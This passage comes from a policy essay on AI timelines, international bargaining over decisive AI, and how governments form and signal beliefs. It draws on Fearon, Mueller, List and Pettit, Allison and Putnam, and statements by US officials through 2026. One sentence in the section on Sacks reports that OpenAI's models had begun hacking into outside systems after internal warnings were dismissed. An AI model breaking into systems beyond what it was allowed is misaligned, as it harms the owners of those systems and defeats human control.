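In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but they acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan put more weight on that condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He told a machine learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still defending the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

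Evidence for both camps appeared in November. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to a meeting of historians, Vinsel (2026) said that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". A week after Vinsel published the talk, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

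These observations are compatible. A proof doesn't require a factory, customers or a regulator's permission, so greater intelligence should produce results in mathematics almost immediately. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do, but only weak evidence of how fast a state could turn that ability into power.

It still makes the threshold much harder to reject on the grounds that AI merely imitates what people have already done. A government that rejects the threshold now has to rely on obstacles outside the AI, as Fearon, Ding and Narayanan do. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike is computationally intractable. This is more vulnerable than Fearon's other supporting arguments, because claims of intractability often rest on unproven assumptions and AI has become good at settling old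 mathematical questions. Fearon's larger point still holds, because a better algorithm cannot supply information that the attacker never collected or a test that it never ran.

Recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to divide people who now agree. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even self-improving AI would face the same external bottlenecks. The practical test for the balance of power would be whether self-improvement let one country's lead grow for years or rivals kept catching up within months.

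### Acting on a threshold that may not exist

Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth. If so, proving Fearon right would not be enough to rule out conflict. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts have attributed to AGI: irresistible military and cyber attack, invulnerable defence, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. A leader who believed AGI had any of these powers might strike a rival's laboratories, even if it had none of them.

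A leader does not have to be convinced that AGI would be decisive to attack a rival. In the earlier two-period example, B attacked if it put the chance of decisive AI next year above 83 per cent, or above about 45 per cent if the conflict would destroy only a tenth of what was at stake. If B is sure that A will have AGI next year but thinks there is an even chance that AGI is decisive, it puts the chance of decisive AI at 50 per cent. It would not start the more destructive conflict, but it would sabotage A's data centres if it expected the damage to stay small.

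Mueller still thinks deterrence would usually hold, because leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognise, though he considers small or deniable attacks harder to prevent than major wars. He also points out that Chinese leaders might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. But he mentions that strategic desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he finds it plausible that leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel similar desperation.

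He advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. The US government would find this difficult, because companies seeking investment have every reason to describe AGI as world-changing, and their claims get more attention than the government's. A government that privately dismissed these claims as marketing could be slow to notice that its rival had taken them literally. Such a government should lose fairly little by reassuring its rival, because it would be giving up a power that it does not think exists, but it won't offer reassurance until it recognises that the rival's fear is sincere.

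### Whether evidence could settle it

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute is more about history and technological change than about AI. It divides the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. The two camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and what path technology takes in the long run.

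The third question is much older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal output, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but claims that a steeper one always replaces it, so the overall curve keeps rising. A sceptic can read the same record as a series of technologies that levelled off. More data about the latest technology will not settle whether a steeper one will follow it.

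Fisher and Severini probably understate how much evidence can settle. Their study dates from January 2025, and after AI's mathematical results in 2026, few people will want to base a policy on the idea that only brains can reason. The remaining two questions are harder to test. Fisher and Severini also ask whether AI will transform society, which is a broader question than whether it will let one state dominate another. A government could believe that AI will transform society but not that it will give any state such dominance.

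Ordinary progress gives little evidence about which camp is right on that narrower question. If both had given a 90 per cent chance to some impressive new result, an observer who found them equally credible before it arrived should still do so afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about their own thesis, saying that a disappointing model should not be taken as evidence for it, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They add that people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact.

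Events could also confirm a decisive threshold more easily than they could rule one out. If a state used AI to dominate its rivals, that would settle the argument, but by then it would be too late to negotiate. If no state does so, a believer can always say that the next system will be the decisive one. Better tests would cover the steps in between, such as whether leads are growing, how long armed forces take to put a new capability into service, and whether AI can find hidden launchers in exercises. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in efforts to agree on indicators with people who expect superintelligence soon. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, which researchers could check fairly easily.

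Belief in the threshold can also create some of the behaviour it predicts. Fisher and Severini note that people who accept it feel pressure to reach it first. Their rivals then see a race, whatever they think about where it leads.

### Agreements that need no threshold

Governments can still agree on measures whose value does not depend on AI being decisive. Fearon's main candidate is joint action against terrorism. He expects AGI to make it easier for individuals and small groups to develop biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. He writes that if anyone on Earth could design and release a deadly, contagious pathogen, more than one of its eight billion people would try. States have some reason to hold back, because they fear retaliation and because an epidemic could reach their own populations, but a terrorist group may not care. The United States and the Soviet Union came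 to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks the leading AI powers might do the same for AI-assisted weapons.

The shared danger can even make a treaty on AI development possible where there was none before. In the last row of the table, both governments put the chance of AGI at 60 per cent, but no deal was possible because B did not see AGI as decisive. Suppose they also agree that if AGI were developed in an unrestricted race, each would lose, on average, a tenth of the prize through accidents or terrorism. A would then accept as little as 0.59 of the prize and B would concede up to 0.66, so they could agree on any share for A between those figures.

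Whether this works depends on why B rejects the threshold. Fearon takes no position on whether AI systems could become a threat in their own right, so a government that followed him could still fear an accident and give something up to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep advanced AI under control without a scientific breakthrough. A government that followed them would see less danger in fast development and would probably prefer measures that limit the damage from misuse, such as better defences.

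Cooperation against terrorism is also difficult, because the same biology laboratory tools can be used to make medicines or weapons, and wide access to them brings large benefits. Fearon considers this problem far worse than it was for nuclear technology and expects forbidden work to be very hard to monitor. He is even less hopeful about agreements against AI propaganda.

The two powers might also promise to keep their AI out of each other's nuclear command systems. This promise would give a government that feared a decisive AI weapon some protection against one, and it would protect the deterrent of a government that trusted in nuclear retaliation. Neither could easily check that the other was keeping the promise, but each could strengthen its own systems without the other's consent.

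## Whether a state can hold a single belief about AI timelines

In the two-timeline model, state A puts the chance of decisive AI at 60 per cent and state B puts it at 10 per cent. A real government may not have a single estimate, because the people in its ministries, intelligence agencies, armed forces and, often, legislature read different reports and do different jobs. If they disagree about AI, a negotiator from the other state has to decide whose estimate to use.

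### Three agencies and a vote

Suppose a government asks three agencies whether it should seek a treaty to halt AI development. All three agree that it should if, and only if, AGI is near and would be decisive.

| | AGI is near | AGI would be decisive | Therefore we need a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Defence ministry | No | Yes | No |
| Intelligence service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
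| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three agencies accept each reason for a treaty, yet two of the three reject the treaty itself. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The defendant can win if the judges vote directly on liability, but lose if they vote on the first two questions and apply the law to the results.

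Only this government's intelligence service believes both that AGI is near and that it would be decisive, and it voted for the treaty. But the government's official positions include both beliefs and a refusal of the treaty. A rival that read them would probably suspect bad faith, because the government would seem to be planning to win the race.

The conflict is even sharper if the agencies also require that inspectors could verify a halt, and each agency doubts a different one of the three conditions. A majority then accepts each condition, but all three agencies reject the treaty.

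A better voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives each member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. Governments therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements. They can let the leader's views prevail, or vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows from them. In the table, voting on the reasons would produce a treaty that two of the three agencies oppose. The agencies might also disagree about which questions are the reasons. Defence officials who are sure that a treaty would be a mistake could start from that view and argue that AGI must be far away.

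Discussion might bring the agencies' views closer together, but a government can't rely on that. The government could also require more than a simple majority. With three questions, a threshold above two thirds rules out contradictions, but for three agencies that means unanimity. The government in the table would then have no official view on any of the questions, although each agency has a firm view on all of them.

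List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments, but combining probabilities can cause similar trouble. Suppose one agency sees a 90 per cent chance that AGI will arrive during the term and a 10 per cent chance that it would be decisive if it did. Another agency holds the reverse, so both put the chance of decisive AI at 9 per cent. If the leader's office averages their answers to each question, it gets 50 per cent for each and concludes that the chance of decisive AI is 25 per cent, nearly three times what either agency believes. For state A in the two-timeline model, this mistake would raise the minimum it will accept from about 0.52 to about 0.56. The office could avoid the mistake by asking the agencies for their final figures and averaging those.

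### Where official estimates come from

Most explanations of foreign policy treat a nation as one rational actor with a single estimate of each option's consequences. Allison (1968) described two other models in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In one, government action is the output of large organisations following their routines. In the other, which he called bureaucratic politics, it results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of power.

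In October 1962 President Kennedy wanted to know whether the Air Force could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a limited strike. The general responsible told him that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. Allison writes that this estimate was false. Air Force planners had not studied a limited strike carefully, because they had classed the missiles as mobile and assumed only extensive bombing would work. A week later, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. By then Kennedy had chosen a blockade, partly because of the Air Force's estimate.

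One part of a government can also hold evidence that reaches another part too late to be used. On 19 September American intelligence chiefs approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. A CIA agent had seen the rear of such a missile there a week earlier, but the report did not reach headquarters until 21 September. Officials who test unreleased AI models could similarly know something that their government's forecasters do not.

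Allison summed up how officials' jobs shape their positions in the phrase "where you stand depends on where you sit". When Congress examined the B-36 bomber, an admiral called it a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it. Similarly, a ministry that funds AI laboratories has reason to predict rapid progress, while one that would pay for the consequences may prefer to wait. Allison expected this rule to work best for disputes about budgets and procurement. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three of his models needed substantial reformulation, so they are more useful as a warning than for predicting what a particular ministry believes.

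### Whose consent an agreement needs

Officials who disagree do not all have the same power over a treaty. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. At Level I the negotiators try to reach a deal with each other, and at Level II each needs support for it at home. Putnam calls this second step ratification, by which he means any process needed to endorse or carry out the deal, including the cooperation of agencies or trade unions. Ratification need not be democratic, and the Japanese military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements that could win enough support at home, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

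The effect on AI talks can be large. Suppose that in each state of the two-timeline model, the leader puts the chance of decisive AI at 60 per cent, the legislature puts it at 10 per cent, and both must consent to a treaty.

| | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| If only the leaders decide | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| If only the legislatures decide | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
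| If both must consent | 0.65 | 0.625 | none |

The two governments contain the same mixture of beliefs, yet they cannot agree because A's leader and B's legislature set the limits, and those two are as far apart as the two states were in the original example. Differing beliefs within each government can therefore block a treaty even when the governments as a whole do not differ.

Whose beliefs about AI timelines matter most depends on the decision. A leader can usually order the sabotage of a data centre without a legislative vote, so the leader's own beliefs matter most for the risk of an attack.

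A leader might also sign a treaty in good faith and then fail to get it ratified. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. It seriously hindered economic cooperation among Western governments from 1985 to 1987, because German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could deliver a promised cut in the American budget deficit, however sincere the president was. Negotiators can exploit such doubts. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Someone negotiating an AI treaty could likewise exaggerate the number of sceptics at home to get better terms.

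Disagreement within a government can also help states reach an agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that foreign pressure helped it win. American negotiators sometimes invited their counterparts to press them harder. Officials who expect AGI soon but cannot persuade their colleagues might likewise welcome a foreign proposal that strengthens their position at home.

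### Two estimates from the same secrets

A dispute over Soviet nuclear forces shows how far official estimates can diverge within one government. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had been adding strategic weapons for a decade, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about what this meant. In 1976 the CIA's director let Team B, a panel of outside experts, review the data behind the official estimate while government analysts prepared the estimate as usual. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* traces this review to the disagreement among the agencies and to the president's board of intelligence advisers, who thought the official estimates had understated Soviet progress.

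Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) records that the panel was told to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimate held. That question invited a correction in only one direction. The choice of experts made such a correction more likely, since Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, describes the panel's members as hardline. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not judge which team was right. In *Team B*, a later article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, two experts considered whether the exercise had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s.

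Both teams had the same evidence, so secrecy cannot explain their disagreement. A Soviet analyst who had obtained only one of the two reports could easily have mistaken it for the American view. A government could repeat the exercise with AI by asking a panel of enthusiasts whether AGI might arrive sooner than its officials think, and the answer would reflect the choice of panel more than the government's belief.

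Even an undisputed estimate may omit the belief that matters. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of American analysis of the Soviet Union, analysts constantly made judgments about Soviet intentions but more often assumed them than stated them, and spent virtually all of their effort on capabilities. Officials writing about AI could similarly count a rival's chips and models in detail without stating their own timeline.

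### Divided responsibility in Washington and Beijing

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing advanced models have little power to make decisions, and those with the power lack the specialised knowledge.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The National Security Agency has much more influence, but its main concerns are intelligence and cyber operations. The Energy Department and its laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified testing of cyber capabilities, though companies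 take part voluntarily. The Treasury secretary, whose department has no traditional role in AI, leads the trade negotiations that led to the new dialogue with China.

China divides work on AI among its internet regulator, its industry and science ministries, its planning commission, its security services and its armed forces. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the others. China's nearest counterpart to the American testing centre is a network of institutes. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. The Asia Society warns that the officials who negotiate may not control the institutions that matter most.

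It also suggests watching which department each government puts in charge, because the choice shows how that government sees the problem. When the United States and China met in Geneva in 2024, neither put arms-control officials in charge of its delegation. The United States sent a technology director from the National Security Council and a State Department technology envoy, and China sent officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

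A state that divides responsibility for AI can still hold a single belief about timelines. Xi Jinping could have a firm timeline that every Chinese ministry follows, even if responsibility is divided as the Asia Society describes. But the division makes it likely that the officials with the best evidence about AI are not the ones whose forecasts shape the negotiations.

### Inferring a belief from what a government does

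A state can still act as if it held one belief. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes three things people might mean by a group's belief. An aggregate belief summarises the members' views, such as by majority or average, and changes with the method of counting. A common belief is one that all the members hold and know the others hold. A corporate belief belongs to the organisation itself and guides its actions, even if many members do not share it or have never considered the question.

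Bargaining theory needs only corporate beliefs, meaning beliefs held by the state as a whole. If a government spends money, passes laws and deploys forces as though AGI will arrive by 2030, then 2030 is its timeline for this purpose, whatever most of its officials privately think. But List puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group is acting as an agent, and the group's actions have to fit together reasonably well. If a science ministry prepares for AGI by 2030 while the finance ministry's forecasts to 2050 leave AGI out, the state may have no single timeline.

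A group can also appear to agree on something that few of its members believe. List cites a study of American attitudes in 1968 that found most white adults grossly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Officials could make a similar mistake about AI if each doubted that AGI was near but assumed that everyone else believed it was. Their government would then act on a timeline that none of them believed, and its policy might change abruptly once a few of them admitted their doubts.

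What people will pay can reveal what they believe. List gives the example of a bet that pays a dollar if a candidate wins an election. Someone who is indifferent to risk and will pay up to 60 cents for it must put the candidate's chances at 60 per cent. A government's spending on precautions reveals its beliefs less precisely. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a measure that would save $20 billion if AGI arrived within five years and would otherwise be useless. If the spending is a deliberate and sensible choice, the government must put the chance of AGI within five years at 5 per cent or more, but the same spending would also make sense if it put the chance at 90 per cent.

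Because governments have reasons to mislead their rivals, evidence that is hard to fake deserves more trust than announcements that are easy to make.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Highest, because the government cannot get it back | Ordinary industrial policy |
| Systems deployed and staff moved | High, because failures harm the government itself | Organisational routine, or confidence in today's AI only |
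| Laws in force | Moderate, because they cost political support, but officials can leave them unenforced | Compromise or lobbying |
| Planning documents | Low | An agency's bid for money or influence |
| Speeches | Lowest | The wishes of the audience |

The evidence that is hardest to fake is usually the least informative about dates. A planning document may name a year, whereas a data centre could be preparation for AGI or an investment in ordinary software. Suppose that 90 per cent of governments that expect AGI soon would build large data centres, but so would 75 per cent of those that do not. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a government build them should raise the chance that it expects AGI soon to only about 55 per cent. Now suppose the government instead prepares to replace most of its own office staff, and that perhaps 30 per cent of governments that expect AGI soon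 would do this, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The chance then rises to about 91 per cent. A cheap step that makes sense only on a short timeline can therefore be stronger evidence than an expensive one that makes sense on any timeline.

Allison warns that "action does not presuppose intention," which applies to every row of the ranking. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba to give Soviet leaders more time to think, but Allison inferred from the ships' reported positions that the Navy had kept to its original line. A Soviet observer who assumed the ships were where Kennedy wanted them would have misjudged him.

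Experts' forecasts are a poor guide to what a state believes. The collection by Kreps and colleagues, published in the United States in September 2025, contains two very different American forecasts. Brundage forecasts AGI for the end of 2027, while Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, between about 2040 and 2055. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, since the editors let each contributor choose one, and Kreps expects systems with some of AGI's properties to arrive sooner. A Chinese official could still use the collection to argue either that Americans expect AGI imminently or that they do not.

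An account of what Washington, Beijing or London expects should say who made each forecast, when they made it and which event they meant. A date in a speech shows what the speaker expects, and is good evidence about the government only if spending, deployments or laws elsewhere in that government fit the date and would be hard to explain without it. Papers that officials wrote for each other deserve more weight than papers they wrote for foreigners, although an agency may also exaggerate to its own treasury. If agencies disagree, knowing which of them could block an agreement is more useful than averaging their views. A government that has published no timeline may have a long one, a secret one or several that it has been unable to reconcile.

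## What Washington expects

American officials have been more willing to call AI a matter of national survival than to say when it will become one. One of the clearest remarks about timing came from Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI and had just left the White House. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said the administration had been preparing for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office" and that the next administration would have to deal with it. Biden left office in January 2025 and his successor's term ends in January 2029, so Buchanan seems to have expected it to arrive between those dates.

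The interview also includes a figure of two to three years, which came from Klein, the interviewer. Buchanan did not object to it. He answered that one could extend the lines on a graph and conclude that the technology was "coming pretty soon" without having a plan for 2027 or 2028. A foreign analyst who recorded "two to three years" as the White House's forecast would be misattributing Klein's figure.

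### Short timelines under Biden

Biden's own instructions to his cabinet were much vaguer. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he wrote that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress, including better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger training datasets, "show little sign of abating". The press summary, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), placed significant effects on national security "in the near future". Neither phrase is a forecast of AGI, since a language model that drafts intelligence reports could also affect national security.

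Biden was more worried about how long the American lead would last. He warned that competitors might soon put more resources into AI than American developers could match without government help. The memorandum has a classified annex on matters such as rivals' use of AI, so the public text may omit some of the administration's conclusions.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The resulting strategy was to keep China from building AGI first, mainly by restricting its supply of advanced chips. In the two-timeline model, these officials resemble the leading state that expects decisive AI soon and expects to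 gain from it.

The history is better evidence of which ideas were circulating than of how firmly any official believed them. Its author thinks that companies promoted the race with China largely for their own benefit, and she discloses that Transformer's main funder paid for work at two of the research organisations that appear to have influenced the administration. The first broad chip controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the alarm that followed ChatGPT can't explain them. Transformer attributes them partly to earlier concerns about AGI.

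Some of the forecasts came from people who wanted something from the government. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The chip controls are some evidence that Washington expects decisive AI soon, because their benefits come before their drawbacks. They hold a rival back while it lacks advanced chips, but they also give it a reason to build its own. If that would take the rival eight years, a government that gives decisive AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year would put the chance that it arrives while the rival is still short of chips at 83 per cent. With a yearly chance of 2 per cent, that figure falls to 15 per cent, and the government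 is more likely to end up regretting that it helped to create a competitor.

### Doubts under Trump

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. That argument fits the longer timeline, but Nvidia also had a commercial interest in continuing to sell, so the chip policy alone would be poor evidence of what the administration expected. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House alongside Sacks, addressed AGI directly, calling the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports.

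Sacks explained his own doubts in a post on X in August 2025 (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He wrote that people who feared AI had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave every other model behind, but the best models had similar scores and the companies kept overtaking each other. According to Sacks, freely available models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and people still had to give models context, prompt them heavily and check what they produced. He also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

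Most of this concerns the size of leads, not the date of AGI. Sacks was describing five American companies. None had pulled away from the others, but that doesn't show whether the United States could pull away from China. The absence of a rapid takeoff by August 2025 was also no great surprise for people with short timelines. Someone who gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year after ChatGPT's release would have put the chance of not seeing it by then at 54 per cent.

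Later events have undercut his point about supervision most. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that by September 2026 OpenAI's models had begun hacking into outside systems, after executives had dismissed internal warnings.

A month before Sacks's post, Trump had made larger claims for AI, writing in his foreword to the July 2025 AI Action Plan that breakthroughs in such technologies could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Both men could be right if power comes from spreading a technology widely, as Jeffrey Ding argues. An official who shares Sacks's view has no capability threshold to forecast and will watch export figures more closely than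 test scores.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the same approach before a House subcommittee in January 2026. His written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), covers deregulation, energy, exports and education but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. He said the United States had a comfortable lead in 2020 but that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. The American delegation to a summit in India the next month had similar priorities, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) combines them with a rejection of global governance.

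Kratsios did not mention AGI in his statement, but the statement was short and about industrial policy, so the omission is only weak evidence that he thought AGI was remote. Still, if he had expected decisive AI within two years, he would probably have asked Congress for more than regulatory certainty.

In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the defence act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The memo doesn't show that Hegseth expected AGI soon, because a military that was slower than its rival to adopt today's AI would also want to speed up.

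### New officials and a larger prize

Sacks gave up day-to-day work on AI early in 2026 and joined the president's council of science advisers. Krishnan prepared to leave in the middle of the year. Influence then passed to a wider group that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

The change removed two prominent sceptics from daily decisions, but it doesn't show that the president had changed his mind. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, was expected to continue their work, and in September Basu still described Sacks as an adviser to Trump.

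The new group got involved because of the danger of models that already existed. Bessent worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which in effect created a licensing system that might later extend to other laboratories. A government can take such steps in response to what a model has already done, without having a view on what models will do in 2030.

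Bessent has nevertheless come close to describing decisive AI. He said in September 2026 that if China were to pull away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). He gave no date, so his remark is consistent with expecting decisive AI either soon or late. In the two-timeline model, a leading state that believes in decisive AI demands much more from a treaty if it expects it soon. Bessent was also speaking at an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news site, where he would have risked little by overstating the stakes.

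On television in July, Bessent agreed with Elon Musk that AI would create so much abundance that Americans would not need to save for retirement, according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). This is a looser clue to his timeline, because it depends on which Americans he meant. A 25-year-old could stop saving even if the abundance took forty years to arrive, but a 50-year-old could stop only if it came within about fifteen. Bessent was also endorsing someone else's prediction on a talk show, not giving a Treasury forecast.

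By October Bessent's tone was more cautious. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) describes him as criticising "alarmism" but accepting the need to "prepare for every occasion". He also told Axios that the laboratories had to take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. These remarks are consistent with taking several timelines seriously, but also with preferring not to choose one.

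Trump has said that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Because that revolution took generations, his comparison is better evidence of how large a change he expects than of how fast he expects it. On 25 September he announced that Scott Bessent would stay at the Treasury and that someone else would be his AI adviser, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

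### Congress asks for a forecast

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to produce something closer to a timeline. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the defence act that became law in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons". It must also assess whether rivals are pursuing AGI, so its work could cover both sides of a mismatch in beliefs about timelines.

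The Pentagon's steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The law doesn't require the report to give a date or probability for AGI. Congress also didn't define AGI, so the committee could make it look near or distant by choosing a weaker or stronger definition. DefenseScoop used IBM's definition in its article on the bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

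It is also unclear how much work the committee has done. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had created it on time or that it had met, though the law doesn't require the department to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before the report is due. Its busy members might also delegate the drafting to subordinates, who would have little authority to settle a dispute about AGI.

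The committee expires at the end of 2027, but that probably doesn't mean Congress expects the question to be settled by then. Another section of the same act gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to finish assessing the major AI systems it already uses. Both dates probably reflect the usual pace of legislation more than any belief about AI.

Some legislators want to act without waiting for a forecast. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

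The bill has not become law. A legislator who expects a fairly long timeline could still support it, because a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe within five years might justify a ban. Casar's narrower priority for the next Congress is to prohibit recursive self-improvement, which suggests that he sees it as the more urgent danger.

### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old term (quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The preamble describes today's most advanced systems as the start of a new era. A reader who took "superintelligence" in its usual sense could conclude that the United States believes superintelligence already exists.

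The legal definition of "Super Intelligence" rules out that reading. A note by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that the order changes the government's terminology but keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The new term therefore includes software that recommends films, and the government has had systems that meet the definition for decades.

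Trump has since treated the phrase as a compliment to the technology. According to Giella, he called it "a much more accurate term" on 4 December, but added that AI "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the phrase for models close to or beyond "the high bar of super intelligence". Federal websites still mix the old and new names.

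The order could still produce something more informative. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a statutory definition, making the deadline 28 November. Officials would have an event to forecast if the definition required a system to outperform people. If it only repeated the present law, they would still have no official term for what Sanders wants to ban, and American negotiators would need one to discuss limits on it with another state.

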